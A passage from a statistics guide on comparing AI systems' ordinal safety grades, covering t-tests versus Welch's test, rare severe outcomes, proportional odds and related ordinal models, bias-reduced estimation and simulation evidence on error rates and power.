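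The central limit theorem states that the average of many independent draws from one distribution with finite variance is approximately normal, whatever that distribution's shape. The average of n grades is therefore close to normal when n is large, with mean μ and variance σ²/n. The difference between two such averages is also close to normal, with mean μ_B − μ_A and variance σ²_A/n_A + σ²_B/n_B.

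The evaluator does not know the true variances and uses sample variances instead. By Slutsky's theorem, the normal approximation still holds in large samples after this replacement. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) set out both steps in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* before they criticise how evaluators rely on them.

Finally, if μ_A = μ_B, then T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, which lies outside ±1.96 in 5% of cases.

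The argument doesn't require equal distances between the categories. Renumbering the severe grade from 5 to 10 changes both means and both variances, but the argument still holds for the new means. It doesn't require normal residuals either. System A's residuals take only five values, and their skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is 0 for a normal distribution, is about 1.8. Averaging divides the skewness by the square root of the sample size, so the average of 100 grades has a skewness of only about 0.18. When both systems have the same distribution and the same number of outputs, the skewness of the two averages cancels in the difference. This is one reason why balanced comparisons of such systems keep their error rate so well in simulations, even with few outputs.

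The argument covers the first two hypotheses, because both imply μ_A = μ_B, but not the third. If two systems have equal latent centres but different mean grades, T grows with the sample size, and the test rejects almost every time once the sample is large enough. A better standard error would not help, because the test is correctly detecting a difference in mean grades, which the evaluator mistakes for a difference in latent centres.

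### Unequal variances and unequal numbers of outputs

Because the linear model has only one σ², the standard t-test pools the two samples into one variance estimate, in which the larger sample has more weight. Under identical distributions this is harmless, because the variances really are equal. Under equal means it may not be. Consider two new systems, C and D:

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
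|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 44% | 30% | 20% | 4% | 2% | 1.9 | 0.97 |
| System D | 70% | 7% | 3% | 3% | 17% | 1.9 | 2.37 |

Suppose C is already deployed and has 400 graded outputs, while D, its proposed successor, has 100. The true variance of the difference in averages is 2.37/100 + 0.97/400 = 0.026, which gives a standard error of 0.162. The pooled variance estimate comes mostly from C and averages about 1.25, which gives a standard error of √(1.25 × (1/100 + 1/400)) = 0.125. The test therefore rejects when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 × 0.125 = 0.245 in either direction. That is only 1.52 true standard errors, and a normal variable falls more than 1.52 standard errors from its mean about 13% of the time.

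If the numbers are reversed, so that the more variable system has the 400 outputs, the pooled test is too cautious instead.

| Outputs from C | Outputs from D | False positives, pooled t-test | False positives, Welch's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 13% | about 5% |
| 250 | 250 | 5% | about 5% |
| 100 | 400 | 1% | about 5% |

With equal numbers of outputs, the pooled and unpooled standard errors are the same, and the problem disappears. Larrabee (2011), in *Ordinary Least Squares Regression of Ordered Categorical Data*, summarises a 1972 review by Glass, Peckham and Sanders, which found too many false positives when the smaller sample came from the more variable population and too few when it came from the less variable one. Knief and Forstmeier (2021), in *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils*, cite an extreme case from the same literature. With 15 and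 5 observations, and ten times as much variance in the smaller group, the false positive rate can reach 23%. They also ran simulations with non-normal data and found practically no difference from normal data. That agrees with the calculation above, which uses only the variances and the sample sizes.

Welch's test corrects this problem by using the statistic T as defined earlier, with a separate variance for each system. It compares T with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the two variances and sample sizes. For 400 outputs from C and 100 from D, this gives about 120 degrees of freedom and a cut-off of 1.98. A difference of 0.28 grade points would have a p-value of about 0.025 in the pooled test and about 0.086 in Welch's.

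A regression can get the same protection from robust standard errors, also called heteroscedasticity-consistent standard errors. The coefficient stays the same, but its variance estimate uses each output's own squared residual e² instead of one σ² for all of them. With a single covariate x, the formula is

Var(β̂₁) = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²eᵢ² / [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]².

When x is 0 for one system and 1 for the other, the robust variance is each system's sum of squared residuals divided by the square of its number of outputs, n, added across the two systems. Welch's variance differs only in dividing by n(n − 1) instead of n², and a common small-sample version of the robust variance, known as HC2, matches it exactly. Unlike Welch's test, robust standard errors also work when the regression includes conversation length or other covariates. Neither method corrects for dependence between grades, such as several grades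 for the same prompt. Knief and Forstmeier consider independence probably the riskiest assumption to violate.

### Few severe cases

The central limit theorem doesn't specify a sample size at which the normal approximation becomes good, and in a safety evaluation the total number of outputs can be a poor guide. Suppose a judge grades every output either 1 or 5, where 5 means severe. The mean grade of n outputs is then 1 + 4K/n, where K is the number of severe outputs, so the mean is close to normal only if K is. The expected number of severe outputs is two both for 100 outputs with a severe rate of 2% and for 10,000 outputs with a rate of 0.02%. K has almost the same skewed distribution in both cases, so the mean is no closer to normal in the larger evaluation.

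With equal numbers of outputs, the consequence is a test that rejects too seldom. When severe cases are rare, T is approximately

(K_B − K_A) / √(K_A + K_B).

With only three severe cases in total, the difference between two systems can't be significant, because even a 3 to 0 split gives a test statistic of 1.73, below the cutoff of 1.96. With four, it can be significant if all four come from the same system. When a system is compared with a copy of itself, the false positive rate is about 1.4% if each sample contains one severe output on average, about 4% if each contains two, and close to 5% if each contains ten. Where the rate is well below 5%, the test also has low power to detect a real difference.

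Unequal sample sizes are more dangerous here, and Welch's test, though designed for unequal variances, makes the problem much worse when the smaller sample has no variation. Suppose an evaluator compares 1,000 outputs from one copy of a system with 100 from another, and both copies have a severe rate of 0.3%. In 74% of such evaluations, the smaller sample contains no severe outputs. Its sample variance is then zero, so Welch's test treats its mean as known exactly, and four or more severe outputs in the larger sample give a significant result. This happens in about 26% of evaluations, and every such result is a false positive. The pooled test has a lower false positive rate, about 7.5%, because it estimates the variance from both samples.

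Intermediate grades reduce this effect, because a sample with no 5s usually contains some 2s and 3s, which give it a positive variance. But on a rubric dimension where nearly every transcript gets a 1, the calculation is approximately correct.

A permutation test avoids the normal approximation. The evaluator pools the grades, reassigns them to the two systems at random many times, and counts how often the difference in means is at least as large as the observed one. If the distributions are identical, every assignment is equally likely, so the error rate stays at or below 5% for any number of outputs and any number of severe cases. But the guarantee covers only identical distributions, and the error rate of a permutation test of the plain difference in means can exceed 5% for systems such as C and D. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an output is severe, Fisher's exact test offers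 a similar guarantee, although Bowyer and colleagues find it overly conservative in small samples.

### What the older simulations tested

Statisticians have checked the large-sample argument many times by simulating grades with no effect and counting significant results. Kromrey and Hogarty compared seven tests for two groups under 192 conditions, with 10,000 pairs of samples for each. They varied the number of categories (five or seven), the group sizes (from 10 and 10 to 100 and 100, with some unequal pairs), the shape of the distribution and the size of the effect. In the 48 conditions without an effect, the false positive rate of the pooled t-test at the 5% level was between 2.8% and 5.5%. It was the only test that stayed within their limits of 2.5% and 7.5% in all 48.

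Their most lopsided five-point distribution comes nearest to safety data, with 80% of the grades in the lowest category and 5% in each of the others. Their cumulative logit model is the proportional odds model. Software can test a covariate's effect in this model with a Wald test, which divides the coefficient by its standard error, or a likelihood ratio test, which compares the fit with and without the covariate.

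| Group sizes | t-test | Proportional odds, Wald | Proportional odds, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 3.3% | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| 10 and 100 | 4.6% | 3.6% | 10.1% |
| 30 and 30 | 4.8% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 30 and 100 | 4.6% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| 100 and 100 | 4.8% | 4.7% | 5.2% |

The tests made for ordinal data also rely on large-sample approximations, and with few outputs these can be worse than the t-test's. By 100 outputs per group, the choice of test hardly affects the error rate, but it can still affect power a great deal because the tests are sensitive to different kinds of difference. With this lopsided shape, 100 outputs per group and a medium effect, the chi-square test detected the difference in 97% of samples, the t-test in 50% and the likelihood ratio test in 34%. Kromrey and Hogarty had defined the effect as a difference in shares, which the chi-square test measures.

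Kromrey and Rendina-Gobioff (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of Regression Analysis Strategies with Discrete Ordinal Variables*, moved from two groups to regressions with 2, 5 or 10 ordinal covariates. They drew 5,000 samples per condition, with 5, 10 or 100 observations per covariate. For single coefficients, the linear model's error rate was mostly between 4% and 7%, but it reached 9% with ten skewed, more strongly correlated covariates and 50 observations. The proportional odds model's rate ranged from 2% to 12% and was highest with many covariates and few observations. With 100 observations per covariate, the two models' rates were again close. The linear model's rate was still often 6%, and part of that excess probably arose because the samples came from artificial populations of 10,000 random cases, in which the coefficients would not have been exactly zero.

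Larrabee fitted linear regressions to outcomes with 2 to 10 categories, using 300 observations and 4,000 repetitions per scenario. The error rate was between 4.3% and 5.5% for every distribution shape, including one with about half the observations in an extreme category. Deviations from 5% of that size are consistent with chance.

Knief and Forstmeier tested the widest range of distribution shapes. They used ten distributions, half of them discrete and some severely skewed, for both the outcome and the covariate. They simulated 50,000 datasets for each of the 100 pairings at several sample sizes. Across all pairings, the type I error rate was between 4.4% and 5.2% with 1,000 observations, and between 3.7% and 5.8% with 100. With 10 observations it ranged from 1.5% to 11%, and the worst pairings combined an outcome and a covariate that both produced outliers. A covariate that records which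 system produced each output has such outliers when one system supplies very few of the outputs.

Very small p-values are less trustworthy than results at the 5% threshold. When Knief and Forstmeier gave both variables their most skewed distribution, with 100 observations, p-values of about 10⁻¹⁰ turned up once in a thousand datasets. Grades have an upper limit and that distribution does not, so the effect should be milder in an evaluation. Researchers who avoid the linear model may choose a specialised model whose own assumptions fail. In the same study, Poisson regressions, which are made for counts, had error rates from 0 to 55% on the five discrete distributions.

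Some methodologists disagree with this lenient view. *Robust statistical methods and the credibility movement of psychological science* argues that violated assumptions are common in practice and that least squares, the method behind the linear model, is not robust to them. Its evidence includes a survey of 440 educational and psychometric measures, almost all of them significantly non-normal. The survey shows that normality is rare, but this matters little because least squares does not need it. The objection is stronger when groups differ in both variance and size.

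The four simulation studies provide little evidence about two systems with the same mean grade and different spreads. In their main simulations, the researchers generated outcomes independently of the covariate, so their null hypothesis was identical distributions, which have equal variances. Larrabee's literature review includes a 1969 simulation by Hsu and Feldt in which groups drew four-point grades from distributions with different variances. The actual error rate differed from the nominal one by an average of 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. This is reassuring, but the simulation covered only a few distributions.

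### Evaluations with fewer than 100 outputs

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested methods specifically for small AI evaluations, with 15 to 100 items. One part of the work simulates grades from 1 to 5 with 13 distributions, including bimodal ones and ones that pile up at an end of the scale. The comparisons are paired, meaning that both systems respond to the same items and the test uses the difference in grade on each item. (Other simulations in the same work deal with errors by the judge.)

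The paired t-test had an average error rate of 4.7% and a worst rate of 9.0%. The worst rate may be due to chance. Arawjo ran several hundred scenarios with 300 repetitions each, and even a test with an exact 5% rate would probably show about 9% in at least one of them. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes, had an average rate of 4.1% and a worst rate of 8.7%. Arawjo recommends it for small evaluations, partly because it is slightly more cautious.

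Confidence intervals differed more. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value, on average and in the worst scenario.

| Method | One system's mean: average, worst | Paired difference: average, worst |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 93.5%, 83.4% | 93.2%, 70.3% |
| t interval | 94.7%, 92.7% | 94.7%, 74.0% |
| t interval on a logit scale | 95.6%, 93.8% | 95.0%, 89.0% |

The ordinary bootstrap interval is the middle 95% of the means of the redrawn samples. Many analysts choose it because it assumes no particular distribution, but it can only reuse the observed grades. If 20 outputs include no 5, no redrawn sample will either. The interval is also too narrow. At 15 outputs, it is about 12% narrower than the t interval, which allows for uncertainty in the variance. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. The best of the three methods rescales the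 grades from 0 to 1 and computes the interval on the log-odds scale, so its ends cannot fall outside the rubric's range.

Arawjo's grade distributions are less concentrated in the lowest category than most safety data. The one nearest the floor puts only about half of the grades there, compared with 69% for system A and far more on many audit dimensions. The pass-or-fail simulations show what happens nearer the ends of the scale, because they include pass rates as low as 2% and as high as 98%. The t interval for a single mean covered the true value only 83.7% of the time for pass-or-fail outcomes, compared with 94.7% for grades. Both kinds of outcome are bounded and discrete, so the lower coverage is probably due to the small number of rare outcomes in each sample.

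Bowyer and colleagues warn of the same weakness. They simulated pass-or-fail evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and with true pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. At 100 questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so a test built on them would have a type I error rate of 7.5% instead of 5%. The intervals did worse with fewer questions, and bootstrap intervals also performed poorly. The standard intervals fail most severely when all the outcomes are the same, because the estimated variance is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

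Their warning is compatible with the t-test's good record in samples of 30. Skewness cancels in a test for a difference between two identical systems, but not in an interval for one system's rate. An evaluator can therefore have a sound test of whether two systems differ but a misleading interval for how often either one does harm.

Bowyer and colleagues do not give a sample size at which the standard method becomes safe, because it depends on the data. For a single share, they recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays sensible near 0% and 100%. If none of 100 outputs is severe, the standard interval for the severe rate runs from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

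## Simulation evidence on bias, type I error and power

The older simulations mainly compared the linear model with the proportional odds model and with standard tests for two groups. They left out the category-specific, location-shift and location-scale models, which analysts often use when proportional odds looks doubtful. Inerle and colleagues fitted all five models to the same simulated grades. Their results bear on whether to treat grades as metric and, if not, how flexible an ordinal model should be.

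### Design of the study

Inerle and colleagues chose the true coefficients, generated data from them, fitted the models and compared the results with the true values. They did this in 4,032 settings with 2,000 data sets each, about eight million in total.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Observations | 250, 500 or 1,000 |
| Categories | 3, 5 or 7 |
| Covariates | 5 or 35, of which none, one or four had an effect |
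| Size of an effect, in log odds | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 or 2 |
| Model that generated the data | Proportional odds, category-specific, location-shift or location-scale |
| Distribution of the grades | Uniform, skewed or unstructured |

In the data from the category-specific model, a covariate's effect changed direction along the scale. With five categories, its coefficients at the four cuts were −u, u, u and −u, so no single odds ratio could describe the effect.

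All covariates followed independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A label that is 0 for half the outputs and 1 for the other half has the same standard deviation, so the effect sizes are comparable to those in a balanced comparison of two systems. The log odds ratio of 0.66 between systems A and B lies between the study's values of 0.5 and 1.

The skewed setting is the closest to safety data. With seven categories, its thresholds give shares of 6%, 6%, 7%, 8%, 11%, 19% and 43%. Most grades are at the top of the scale, whereas safety grades are mostly at the bottom. This doesn't affect the tests, because in all five models reversing the order of the categories changes the signs of the coefficients for level but not their size. In the unstructured setting, the lowest and middle categories are each a little more than twice as likely as any other.

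Inerle and colleagues ran a Wald test at the 5% level for every coefficient. With 2,000 data sets, a test with a true error rate of 5% would show a rate between about 4% and 6%, so deviations within that range mean little.

Many of the fits failed to converge. Software fits an ordinal model in repeated steps, and the fit has converged when further steps no longer change the result. The proportional odds model failed to converge in less than 0.01% of fits in every setting, but the other ordinal models failed much more often.

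| Model | Settings where every fit converged | Settings where at least 5% failed | Settings where at least 20% failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-shift | 2,454 | 105 | 3 |
| Category-specific | 1,537 | 639 | 382 |
| Location-scale | 1,827 | 1,150 | 807 |

In 66 settings, no location-scale model converged. Failures were most common with many covariates, few observations and large differences in spread. The number of parameters partly explains these failures. With 35 covariates and seven categories, the proportional odds model has 41 parameters and the category-specific model has 216, which is nearly one for each of the 250 observations in the smallest data sets.

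### Bias in the estimated effects

The proportional odds and location-scale models gave estimates that were too large on average, while the category-specific and location-shift models gave estimates that were too small. The size of the true coefficient affected bias the most, with larger effects producing larger bias. More covariates also increased bias, and more observations reduced it, though some remained even with 1,000 observations.

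In the published charts, the average error reaches about 0.6 for the proportional odds model and about −0.8 for the category-specific model. These are the extremes over all settings, but they are large. An error of 0.6 on a true coefficient of 2 would raise the odds ratio from 7.4 to 13.5. Inerle and colleagues link large biases to skewed grades in their abstract, but in their detailed results the grade distribution has no relevant influence on the average bias.

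The coefficients for spread showed a similar split. The location-shift model underestimated them, and the underestimation grew with more categories and more informative covariates, while the location-scale model overestimated them slightly. In the location-shift model, the bias in level and the bias in spread had a correlation of 0.45.

Inerle and colleagues did not measure the linear model's bias, because its coefficient is on a different scale from the log odds ratios that generated the data. In a comparison of two systems, the linear coefficient estimates the difference in mean grade, which is 0.37 grade points for systems A and B. This estimate is the difference between two unbiased sample means, so it is also unbiased, however few outputs there are. With a continuous covariate such as conversation length, the coefficient estimates the slope of the straight line that best fits the mean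 grades, even where the true relation flattens near the end of the scale.

### Why small samples exaggerate odds ratios

The upward bias of the proportional odds model comes from maximum likelihood estimation, and it appears even when the model is exactly right. For example, suppose 20% of a system's outputs are harmful, so the log odds are log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If one sample contains 10% harmful outputs and another contains 30%, the two shares average to the correct 20%, but their log odds, −2.20 and −0.85, average to −1.52 instead of −1.39. This happens because the log odds curve is steeper towards 0% and 100%.

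For a true share p and n outputs, the average error is approximately

bias ≈ (2p − 1) / (2np(1 − p)).

The estimated log odds of a harmful output are biased away from zero. The bias is negative when p, the probability of a harmful output, is below one half and positive when p is above one half. Doubling the number of outputs halves the bias. These results are approximate and break down when the expected number of harmful outputs is very small, because a sample with none has log odds of minus infinity.

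Regression coefficients behave similarly. Nemes, Jonasson and colleagues (2009), in *Bias in odds ratios by logistic regression modelling and sample size*, drew repeated samples from an artificial population of 100,000 people. The outcome was a yes-or-no illness, and the true coefficients were 2 for a continuous covariate and −0.9 for a yes-or-no covariate. A curve fitted to their results puts the average estimate of the first coefficient at 2.011 + 23.9/n, where n is the sample size, which is 2.25 with 100 people and 2.06 with 500. The average estimate of the second was also too far from zero, at about −0.99 with 100 people.

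In any one study, this bias is usually much smaller than the standard error. Nemes and colleagues warn that when an analyst pools many small studies, the random errors average out but the bias does not. An evaluator who averaged the odds ratios from 50 audits of 100 outputs each would face the same problem. Fitting one model to all the outputs would reduce the bias.

*Improved estimation in cumulative link models* (Kosmidis, 2018) gives an example similar in form to an evaluation. One rater graded 106 applications to a doctoral programme from 1 to 5. Kosmidis fitted a proportional odds model with five covariates and simulated 100,000 new sets of grades from it, treating its estimates as the true parameter values.

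| Covariate | True coefficient | Bias, maximum likelihood | Bias, reduced-bias estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative test score | 1.993 | 0.132 | 0.002 |
| Verbal test score | 0.892 | 0.055 | 0.002 |
| Interest in American politics | 2.816 | 0.208 | 0.002 |
| Interest in political theory | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Gender | 1.215 | 0.077 | 0.003 |

The four sizeable coefficients were 6% to 7% too large, and the one near zero was almost unbiased. This pattern explains how a test can have the correct type I error rate even when the estimator is biased. In a balanced comparison of two systems with identical distributions, every possible result is as likely as the same result with the systems swapped, so the errors in the log odds ratio average to zero. Finite-sample bias therefore exaggerates real differences but does not bias the estimate when there is no difference.

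It does not explain why the category-specific and location-shift estimates in the 2026 study were too small. The fitting procedure may have stopped early to keep the lines for the different cuts in order, leaving the coefficients short of their best values. Inerle and colleagues do not test this explanation.

### Reduced-bias estimation

Maximum likelihood finds the coefficients at which the slope of the log-likelihood, U(δ), equals zero. Here δ stands for all the model's parameters. In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed solving a slightly different equation:

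U(δ) − F(δ)b(δ) = 0,

where b(δ) is the leading part of the bias, the part that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and F(δ) measures how much information the data contain. The solution no longer has that part of the bias. Kosmidis worked out the equation for cumulative models and showed that an analyst can solve it by adjusting the counts of grades. The procedure adds small amounts to some counts, fits the model as usual, recalculates the amounts from the new estimates, and repeats until nothing changes.

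For the grades of a single system with no covariates, the adjustment adds one half to each of the counts in the lowest and highest categories. If 4 of 20 outputs lie above a cut, the ordinary estimate of the log odds is log(4/16) = −1.39 and the corrected estimate is log(4.5/16.5) = −1.30. If none of the 20 lies above it, the ordinary estimate is minus infinity and the corrected estimate is −3.71.

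The second case matters more for safety evaluations. If a system produces no severe outputs, its coefficient at the top cut of a category-specific model can become infinite, and the Wald test then fails without warning. Kosmidis illustrates this with 72 ratings of the bitterness of wine from 1 to 5. Half the wine came from grapes crushed warm and half from grapes crushed cold. All seven ratings of 5 went to warm wines, and all five ratings of 1 went to cold ones. The table shows the effect of temperature at each cut, with standard errors in brackets.

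| Cut | Maximum likelihood | z | Reduced-bias estimator | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 25.10 (112,072.69) | 0.00 | 2.62 (1.52) | 1.72 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 2.15 (0.59) | 3.65 | 2.05 (0.58) | 3.54 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 2.87 (0.82) | 3.52 | 2.65 (0.75) | 3.51 |
| Between 4 and 5 | 26.55 (193,125.63) | 0.00 | 2.96 (1.50) | 1.98 |

The software reported convergence, but it gave a z-value of zero at the top cut, which looks like no evidence of a difference even though the split was seven to none. The z-value was zero because the estimate had diverged towards infinity and its standard error had grown even faster. Fisher's exact test gives that split a p-value of about 0.01 if the ratings are treated as independent. An evaluator comparing a system that had seven severe outputs with one that had none could get the same misleading zero.

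Adding a fixed constant to every count also prevents infinite estimates, but the result depends on how the analyst lays out the table. In an artificial example with 35 observations, Kosmidis added one half to every cell. For the same data, the p-value was 0.106 with the second group split over two rows and 0.045 with the rows merged. The reduced-bias estimator gave the same answer for both layouts.

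Its confidence intervals can still be inaccurate in small samples. Kosmidis listed every possible table of four grades for two groups of 3, 5 or 10 observations and calculated how often the intervals contained the true effect. They were slightly too wide for moderate effects and never contained extremely large ones. A finite number of tables gives a finite number of intervals, so a large enough effect lies outside all of them. The problem shrinks quickly as samples grow.

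The correction also applies to the log odds ratio, not automatically to quantities calculated from it. An unbiased log odds ratio gives a biased odds ratio because exponentiation is nonlinear. In *Focused median bias reduction*, Benussi, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) aim instead for an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. Exponentiation preserves this property because an estimate above the true log odds ratio is also above the true odds ratio once both are exponentiated. Their formula corrects whichever quantity the analyst wants to report. It subtracts the estimated bias and adds κ₃/(6κ₂), where κ₂ is the variance of the estimate and κ₃ measures its skewness. They derived the formula for continuous data but also apply it to ordinal outcomes, and the terms it needs are available for cumulative models.

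### False positives for covariates with no effect

In the simplest test of type I error, Inerle and colleagues generated grades from the proportional odds model with no effects. Their baseline had three categories, five covariates and a uniform distribution. They then changed one feature at a time. The table gives the worst results for 250 observations, unless otherwise noted.

| Setting | Linear and proportional odds | Worst results among the other models |
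|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Close to 5% | About 8%, location-shift test of spread |
| 35 covariates | Linear slightly below 5%, proportional odds slightly above | About 15%, location-shift test of spread; about 16%, both location-scale tests with 500 observations |
| Seven categories | Close to 5% | About 15% for each of the six category-specific coefficients |
| Skewed grades | Close to 5% | About 50%, location-shift test of spread |
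| Unstructured grades | Close to 5% | Similar to the baseline |

The 15% error rate for the category-specific model applies to each coefficient separately. An evaluator who reported a difference whenever any of the six was significant would have a higher error rate. That rate would be 62% if the tests were independent, but they are correlated, so it is lower. Even if each test had the correct 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false positive among the six would exceed 5%. A joint test of all six coefficients avoids the part of the problem that comes from running several tests.

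With 35 covariates and 250 observations, only 12 of the 2,000 location-scale fits converged, far too few to estimate an error rate. Where more fits converged, the published error rate still applies only to the data sets whose fits converged.

Inerle and colleagues also tested covariates with no effect in data where another covariate did have one. When that other covariate changed both the level and the spread of the grades, the linear and proportional odds tests again stayed closest to 5%. The proportional odds test gave slightly too many false positives with 35 covariates and few observations, and the excess disappeared in larger samples. The location-shift test of spread had an error rate of about 20% even in the baseline. (The study's results for a covariate that changes only the spread are less favourable to the linear model, and the next section covers them.)

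Surprisingly, the category-specific model gave false positives far more than 5% of the time when fitted to data generated from that same model, and the rate rose with the number of observations. With seven categories, an informative covariate had six coefficients, two of which were truly zero, and tests of those two were significant at least 60% of the time.

A shortage of data cannot explain an error rate that grows with the sample size. If the fitted model is correct and the software has found the maximum of the likelihood, the rate should approach 5% as the sample grows. The 50% rate under skew is also suspicious, because that setting had only three grades and about 15 expected cases in the rarest one. Something probably went wrong in the fitting or in the standard errors. Inerle and colleagues ignored the software's many warnings, and they acknowledge that this may have made the three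 complex models look worse than they are.

These error rates are therefore better evidence about running the complex models with default software and reading off the p-values than about the models themselves. The difference matters little for practical advice, since many analysts work that way. But an analyst who heeds the warnings and uses a likelihood ratio test or a resampling method may get much better results.

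The favourable results for the linear model do not have this weakness, because least squares has an exact solution and cannot fail to converge. They also agree with the large-sample argument and with the simulations by Knief and Forstmeier.

### Power and the recommendation

In the baseline setting with 250 observations, the linear, proportional odds, location-shift and location-scale tests of a shift in level had almost the same power. The category-specific tests had slightly less power for medium-sized effects, and adding categories increased the difference. With 35 covariates, the power curves hardly changed, but most location-scale models failed to converge.

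A standard approximation gives an idea of the sizes involved. For a covariate with standard deviation 0.5, the standard error in the proportional odds model is roughly

√(12 / (n(1 − Σp³))),

where the sum runs over the shares p of all the grades. With 250 observations and three equally common grades, this is 0.23. The power is then about 14% for a coefficient of 0.2, 58% for 0.5 and 99% for 1.

When grades are skewed, comparing the models by power alone would be misleading, because a test that is significant half the time when there is no effect will also often be significant when there is one. Only the linear and proportional odds tests combined an acceptable type I error rate with good power, and they needed fairly large effects to achieve good power. The power of the location-scale test of level barely increased with effect size.

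Inerle and colleagues recommend the proportional odds model when in doubt. They would use a model with a spread coefficient only when there are strong reasons against a single coefficient for level, and they advise against the category-specific model in general. They found the linear model about as reliable as the proportional odds model, but prefer the latter for its fit and interpretation because it does not treat the categories as equally spaced.

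The ordinal model does not assume equal steps between safety grades, but this is a weaker reason to prefer it than it may appear, because the model assumes equal odds ratios instead. Which assumption is less harmful depends on how the systems differ. All the power simulations that compared the two models used equal odds ratios.

### Data with very few severe grades

The study leaves out data with very rare grades, which make safety evaluations difficult. In its skewed setting, every category held at least 6% of the grades when covariates had no effect. By comparison, 2% of system A's outputs were severe, and severe outputs are far rarer on many audit dimensions. Inerle and colleagues also replaced any data set in which a category had fewer than five observations, redrawing up to 1,540 samples in some settings.

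This rule would discard many ordinary safety evaluations. If 250 outputs follow system A's distribution, the expected number of severe outputs is 5.7, and about a third of such data sets contain fewer than five. With a severe rate of 1%, the rule would discard about 89% of data sets. The rule would also make severe harm look more common than it is, because the data sets retained under system A's distribution contain 6.9 severe outputs on average instead of 5.7.

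Other researchers restrict their simulations in a similar way. *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data* (2025) compared the power of four tests in two-group trials with seven ordered outcomes. It excluded settings in which fewer than 8,000 repetitions contained all seven categories. This keeps the power estimates stable but leaves the rarest outcomes unstudied.

Turner, Bramante and Murray (2025) simulated medical trials with sparser data in *Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes*. Each trial had two groups and 1,000 patients. In one population, 70% of the control group had no bad outcome, 18% had low blood oxygen, 9% visited an emergency department, 2% went to hospital and 1% died. These shares are very close to system A's. With no treatment effect, the proportional odds model gave a false positive in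 4% of 2,000 trials. This supports using the model with a group label as the predictor and few severe cases, although about ten deaths per trial is still more severe cases than many evaluations have.

### Two systems instead of many covariates

The study used 5 or 35 normally distributed covariates, whereas most safety comparisons have a system label and perhaps a few other covariates. The normal covariates were an easy case for the linear model because they have no small group whose few outputs could dominate the result, and because a covariate with no effect leaves the variance of the grades equal everywhere. The study therefore does not test the combination of unequal variances and unequal sample sizes that distorts the pooled t-test's type I error rate.

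The label is the easier case for the category-specific model, because the model's lines cannot cross when there are only two systems and no other covariates. Selman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials*, simulated this situation in 162 scenarios, with 3, 7 or 11 categories and between 1,500 and 10,000 patients in two groups. Their version of the category-specific model gave odds ratios with negligible bias in most scenarios. When only the top cut departed from proportional odds, its 95% intervals contained the true value 93.8% to 96% of the time.

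In that last case, when there were many categories and a larger effect, the proportional odds model's intervals for the odds ratio at the top cut almost never contained the true value. A single odds ratio can therefore poorly describe the effect on the severe grade, even when the model's test for any difference is sound.

Sparse data are also a problem for the category-specific model with a group label. When Selman and colleagues applied it to a real COVID-19 trial, it gave erratic estimates for categories with few or no patients. They suggest fitting a separate logistic regression at each cut in such cases. Turner and colleagues had a similar problem with data from 1,323 patients and merged death with hospital admission to make their model converge. A safety evaluator could merge grades 4 and 5 for the same reason, but would then be unable to see the difference between them. The general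 advice against category-specific effects is therefore too strong for a simple comparison of two systems, provided that each system has enough outputs on both sides of every cut.

All of these simulations also used independent observations, unlike an audit that grades several transcripts from each seed or uses several judges for each transcript.

### Power when most outputs are harmless

Power falls when most outputs are graded harmless, even if the type I error rate stays at 5%. In the approximation above, if 95% of 250 outputs get this lowest grade, the standard error rises from 0.23 to 0.58, and the power to detect a coefficient of 1 (an odds ratio of 2.7) falls from 99% to about 41%.

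The linear and proportional odds models also differ more in power when some grades are much more common than others. With equally common grades, their power is nearly the same, because the proportional odds test works much like a comparison of ranks, and the ranks are then evenly spaced. If the shares are 70%, 18%, 9%, 2% and 1%, moving an output from grade 1 to grade 2 changes its rank about 29 times as much as moving it from grade 4 to grade 5, because it passes far more of the sample. The linear model gives both moves equal weight because it treats the grades as evenly spaced.

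Two scenarios from Turner and colleagues show how much this can matter. In the first, the treatment improves the odds by a factor of 1.47 at every cut. In the second, it prevents three quarters of cases of the three worst outcomes and moves those patients to the second-best outcome, so the share with no bad outcome stays at 70%. The mean grade falls by 0.12 in both. The power of the t-test can be calculated from the published shares, assuming groups of 500.

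| Scenario | Outcomes 3 to 5, control and treatment | Power, proportional odds | Power, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same odds ratio at every cut | 12% and 8.5% | 78% | about 71% |
| Three quarters fewer of the three worst outcomes | 12% and 3% | 15% | about 77% |

In the first scenario, the proportional odds model has a small advantage because its assumption holds. In the second, it fails to detect a large reduction in serious outcomes 85% of the time. A safety measure that turned harmful replies into slightly harmful ones, without increasing the number of harmless replies, would produce the same pattern.

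Comparing the shares above the second cut detected the change in nearly every simulated trial of the second scenario, but the evaluator would have to choose that cut before seeing the grades. Turner and colleagues also tried a plain average of the log odds ratios at the four cuts. It had 85% power in the second scenario but only 30% in the first, where noise in the odds ratios for the rarest outcomes obscured the effect at the other cuts.

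## Differences in spread and floor effects

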